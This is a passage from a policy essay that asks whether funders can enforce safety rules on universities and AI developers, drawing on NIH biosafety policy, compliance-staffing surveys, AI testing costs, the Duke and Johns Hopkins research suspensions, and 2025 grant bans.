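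Toffel and Short had found a similar pattern in pollution itself in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. Facilities that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer accidental toxic releases on average, and regulators inspected them less. The improvement was clear among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of it among the others. If regulators cut back inspections at every facility that makes this commitment, they will therefore neglect some of those that most need inspecting.

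The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024 met one of Short and Toffel's two conditions, because companies signed without an explicit threat of punishment, but failed the other, because no regulator was inspecting them. NIH's draft biosafety policy fails the condition that the pledges met, since a university would have to sign an assurance of compliance or lose its funding. On this evidence, NIH would need to inspect universities after they signed, particularly those with bad records. The evidence may not apply to university laboratories, however, because Short and Toffel studied factories, and the companies had chosen to sign.

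### Funders that also enforce the rules

A funder that stops a vaccine trial because a university skipped a precaution loses the results it wanted and may have wasted several years' money. Konisky and Teodoro describe the same problem for regulators of public bodies. A fine on a town's water utility takes money from the people who drink the water, and nobody could credibly threaten to close the US Navy for breaking an environmental rule. Regulators may also sympathise with managers they see as fellow public servants.

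Hadshar lists four sets of American biosafety rules under which the same body paid for research and judged its safety, including the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA. She is 75% confident that this is a conflict of interest. She also quotes Nelson Wivel, who thought NIH had carried out both roles "with no evidence of significant compromise". Wivel had run the NIH office responsible for the guidelines, so he knew the subject well but was partly judging his own work.

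Wivel was also writing about NIH's advance review of proposals, which is easier for a funder than punishing a breach. A funder that rejects a dangerous proposal can give the money to another scientist and still get useful research. If it enforces a condition when the work is half finished, it loses something it has already paid for. NIH could therefore have reviewed proposals carefully but enforced its conditions weakly.

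Moving enforcement to a separate agency would remove the conflict, but not the reluctance to punish public bodies. The Environmental Protection Agency doesn't pay for the electricity or drinking water supplied by the facilities it regulates, yet it and the states fined public facilities less often than private ones.

### Who decides and who loses the money

In the grant example, the university would lose $50 million, but a researcher decides at the bench whether to take the precaution. Suppose the university has 1,000 research groups and would spread the loss evenly. Each group's share would be $50,000, and its expected loss from one group's breach would be

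0.02 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $50

A researcher would hardly delay an experiment by an hour to avoid an expected loss of $50. The funder might cut the researcher's own grant first, which would raise the expected loss, but probably not enough to matter when the chance of a penalty is 0.1%.

The university can solve this by supervising its researchers, if its safety staff have the authority. Biosafety professionals at the meeting that Gillum and Vogel describe said that raising concerns could damage their relationships and influence, and that they sometimes softened or delayed warnings. So the people the university employs to protect its grants take a professional risk when they do that work. These are the participants' own accounts, and researchers might well describe safety officers as obstructive.

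ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety, asked its members for ideas and sent a selection to NIH in March. One member wanted compliance to be part of the grant review, because researchers often learn of their duties only when the university is about to sign the agreement. Another proposed that NIH consider an institution's safety record when awarding grants. This proposal drew nine "likes", more than most other comments, but that is too few to show what members in general think.

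Turning down applicants with poor safety records would have an advantage over withdrawing grants, because it wouldn't stop research already under way. The researcher would also lose the money personally. NIH already penalises its own scientists personally. But counting every reported accident against an applicant could discourage honest reporting, so funders would do better to penalise hiding accidents and failing to fix their causes.

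### Safety staff at universities

Committees that review biological hazards are less likely to have full-time support staff than committees that oversee research on animals or people. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs* reports a national survey in which 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 86% for the animal research committee and 85% for the committee on research with people. Most institutions (83%) had a full-time employee in the wider biosafety programme, so many of those without committee staff would still have had someone to deal with a spill.

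The difference probably has more to do with the rules than the danger. Federal law requires committees for most animal research, and for research on people that the government funds or that supports an application to the FDA. The biosafety committee exists mainly because of a grant condition. Workloads may also differ, since a hospital can have many more patient studies than gene-splicing projects. ABSA International wants NIH to set expectations for funding and authority comparable to those for the other two committees. Its members would benefit from the extra jobs, but the survey suggests that the shortage is real.

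Trial reporting had even fewer people. In the 2018 survey of academic organisations' reporting policies, 287 of 366 organisations (78%) had given somebody the job of registering and reporting trials. Those 287 devoted a median of 0.08 of a full-time post to it, or a little over three hours of a 40-hour week. Only 19% of all the organisations used software to check compliance, and only one had ever penalised a researcher. The answers date from before the Final Rule's compliance deadline, and many of the organisations ran few trials, so three hours may have been enough for some of them, while large university hospitals surely employed more staff.

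Neither survey compared staffing with violations, so neither shows that extra staff improve compliance. Staff probably make some difference to reporting, given how much better the experienced trial sponsors did. For laboratory safety, the effect would depend on whether the new employee visited laboratories or filled in forms. Gillum and Vogel worry that unclear rules push institutions to focus on proving that they comply instead of managing the danger, and a bigger office could end up producing more proof of compliance.

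The way the US government funds universities makes it harder for them to hire these people. A grant covers the direct costs of a project, such as salaries and chemicals, plus a percentage for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. Since 1991, the government has capped the administrative portion at 26% of most direct costs. A university already at the cap gets no extra money for hiring another person to support a review committee, even if a new federal rule makes the post necessary. In February 2025, NIH tried to limit all indirect costs to 15%, which would have left much less for such staff, but the courts blocked it.

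A funder's grant for a named safety post would reach the safety office, whereas a general increase in overheads might go towards a new building. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) suggests remedies for poor compliance by public bodies, including assistance and stronger incentives. Assistance suits a university that wants to comply but has no budget, while a university that has the money and spends it on something else needs a penalty.

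### What AI testing and compliance cost

The cost of testing an AI model depends on what the test is for. In 2022 Stanford researchers ran 30 language models through a large set of automated tests of accuracy, bias, toxic language and other qualities. They spent about $38,000 on access to commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of chip time on the rest. If chip time is priced at $2 an hour, the total would be about $77,000, or roughly $2,600 per model, which a university laboratory can afford.

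Tests for dangerous abilities are more expensive because they need skilled people. To measure how long human experts take to complete a set of computing tasks, METR collected 563 attempts totalling more than 1,500 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost more than $150,000, not including the cost of testing any models. Other developers can reuse the results, so a public body could reasonably pay for such work once and share it. Testing whether a model helps a novice to grow a virus requires a laboratory and volunteers, and has to be repeated as models improve.

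Legal compliance is mostly a fixed cost. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda, estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up for high-risk AI, such as recruitment software, and about €71,400 a year maintaining it. The setup cost would be 19% to 33% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €1 million, but at most 0.03% for one with revenue of €1 billion. Companies that already have such a system, as medical device makers do, would spend much less.

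Those figures predate the final AI Act and don't cover the most advanced models. At a generous guess, a frontier developer might need 100 specialists at $500,000 each. That would be $50 million a year, or 0.25% of the roughly $20 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in the spring of 2026. A university group with a budget of $2 million would spend 7.5% of it on one specialist at $150,000. California's law partly allows for this difference by placing lighter duties on smaller developers, and the EU's AI Act exempts models that a laboratory develops and uses only for scientific research.

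Cost is therefore a real problem for universities that release a powerful model, but most never release one. A professor who publishes a small research model has little reason to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and requiring the test would mainly produce paperwork.

### Rich companies that neglect their promises

Lack of money is not the main reason AI companies break their promises, since even the largest companies break more than a few. xAI could have afforded to publish a model card for Grok 4. Companies that had already described their models' abilities at length in public could have added their safety test results at almost no cost.

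The main expense is often delay, which a company can't avoid by hiring more people. Take a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year whose next model would raise sales by 10%. A two-week delay for testing would cost it

2/52 × 10% × $20 billion = about $77 million

That is more than the annual cost of the 100 specialists. Delay also hurts a university laboratory, since another group may publish first, but the laboratory doesn't lose $5.5 million a day. In the inequality, a wealthier organization can more easily afford the staff and equipment in c, but it loses more money for each day of delay.

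Computing power creates a similar conflict. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Although the company had plenty of chips, it couldn't use the team's share to train or run products.

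OpenAI had also never said how it would measure the 20% or when the team would get it, so outsiders couldn't check whether it kept its promise. A company that breaks such a promise risks some embarrassment if an employee talks to a journalist. More money for safety would not have given the company much more reason to keep its promise, but publishing the team's computing time every quarter might have.

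### The suspensions at Duke and Johns Hopkins

A funding condition can work quickly. In May 1999, American officials stopped nearly all federally funded research on people at Duke University Medical Center, about 2,000 studies. The Office for Protection from Research Risks, then part of NIH, had inspected Duke the previous December and found serious weaknesses in how its committee reviewed and monitored research, and Duke's response didn't satisfy the office. Four days after the suspension began, Duke had agreed to a plan that included a second committee and more training, and the research resumed.

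Two years later Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. In July 2001 the office's successor suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people. Hopkins protested that the suspension was unwarranted but submitted a plan within days. Officials then let the work restart, though many studies had to be reviewed again first. Hopkins added committees so that members could discuss each new study at a full meeting, which often hadn't happened before.

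These officials could afford to use their penalty because it was reversible. Hopkins received about $300 million from NIH in 2000, or a little over $800,000 a day, so a five-day halt affected roughly $4 million of research. Taking away a year's grants would have destroyed projects and jobs, while a short halt could end as soon as the university fixed the problem. (Both suspensions allowed exceptions where stopping treatment would have harmed patients.)

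The legal procedure was also simple. An institution needs a government-approved written assurance before it can do federally funded research on people. By suspending the assurance, officials stopped thousands of studies at once without having to argue about each grant. Their office existed to protect research subjects and gave out no grants, so the lost research did not count against it, even when it was part of NIH. This suggests that a funder can enforce its own rules if it gives the task to people whose success doesn't depend on the research. The government still moved the office out of NIH in 2000, partly because of the apparent conflict of interest.

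Until shortly before the suspension at Duke, universities had little reason to fear any of this. In 1998 the health department's inspector general criticised the office for making hardly any site visits. After Duke, the office suspended research at several other institutions, including the University of Illinois at Chicago and Virginia Commonwealth University. A university that heard of several suspensions in two years would have good reason to raise its 5% estimate.

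Apply this to the grant example. Suppose the funder found 10% of breaches and responded to 60% of those with a halt worth $4 million. The expected loss would be

0.10 × 0.60 × $4,000,000 = $240,000

That exceeds the $200,000 cost of the precaution, with a penalty less than a tenth of the original $50 million.

The suspensions were less successful than the speed of the response suggests. Hopkins still had weak committee procedures two years after Duke's widely publicized suspension, so the threat had not deterred everyone, and officials acted there only after Roche died. Universities quickly changed their committees, training and paperwork, but nobody has shown how many injuries those changes prevented. Critics later complained that frightened universities made ethical review slower and more defensive.

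### Grant bans since 2025

President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research is harsher. It requires agencies to add new terms to their life-science grants. An institution that breaks them may lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government may treat a breach by one grant recipient as a breach by that recipient's employer. Recipients must also agree that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act.

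A five-year ban raises the penalty a great deal, but it may lower the chance that anyone imposes it. For a university with $100 million a year in life-science grants, the ban would cost $500 million, ten times as much as in the grant example. If officials became ten times less willing to use it, the expected loss would still be

0.02 × 0.005 × $500,000,000 = $50,000

Making the employer responsible gives universities a stronger reason to supervise their scientists. But officials would then have to punish thousands of innocent researchers for what one laboratory did, unless they used the discretion that the word "may" gives them.

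No university seems to have received the order's five-year ban so far, but the government has used the order to suspend research. In July 2025 the journal *Science* reported that NIH had told scientists to suspend dozens of projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a microbe more harmful or contagious. NIH stopped these projects because of the type of work and did not accuse the scientists of breaking a rule, so a careful scientist could lose a project as easily as a careless one.

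In January 2025 the health department had already used older powers to bar EcoHealth Alliance and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years. EcoHealth is a non-profit that had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The department found, among other failings, that EcoHealth had submitted a progress report almost two years late and had not promptly reported an experiment in which a modified virus grew faster than the grant allowed. EcoHealth disputed the findings.

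The ban shows that the government will sometimes impose the maximum penalty on a publicly funded body. But the report had been due in 2019, and officials acted only after congressional hearings and years of argument about the origin of COVID-19. Few laboratories that file a late report will attract that much attention, so most can still expect a reminder at worst.

Universities now have other reasons to take funding threats more seriously. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million of grants to Columbia and froze more than $2 billion at Harvard, mainly over its claims that they had tolerated antisemitism. In July Columbia agreed to pay $200 million to settle. In September a federal judge ruled that the Harvard freeze was illegal.

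These cases show that the government is willing to withhold very large sums, but they do little for laboratory safety. A penalty deters a university from a breach only if the breach makes the penalty more likely. If administrators think that their grants depend on politics, they have a reason to hire lawyers and lobbyists, but no extra reason to buy safety cabinets.

### AI developers that depend on public money

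A funding condition can influence an AI developer only if the developer needs the funder's money or computers, as some do. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised $75 million, and Nvidia another $77 million, to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds open models. The Swiss universities behind the Apertus model trained it on a national supercomputer. A funder could require such developers to run specified safety tests before they release a model, and pay for the tests in the same grant.

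A safety standard may work better as a condition of access to public computing than as a condition of a grant. The computing centre can see who is using its chips and how much they use, so it would notice a training run larger than the one it approved. It can also suspend an account for a few days and then restore it, much as officials did with research at Duke. The centre would have more trouble judging whether the team had tested the finished model properly, and the team can take the model's weights away on a hard drive. The standard would therefore have to require the tests before the centre released the weights or granted more computing time.

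The companies that train the most capable models mostly use their own computers or rent them from other companies, and a threat to withdraw public money would hardly affect them. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if a company with annual revenue of $20 billion received the full $200 million in one year, it would be 1% of that revenue. If the chances of detection and punishment were the same as in the grant example, the expected loss from breaking a safety condition in such a contract would be $200,000, less than the cost of delaying the release in the earlier calculation by an hour.
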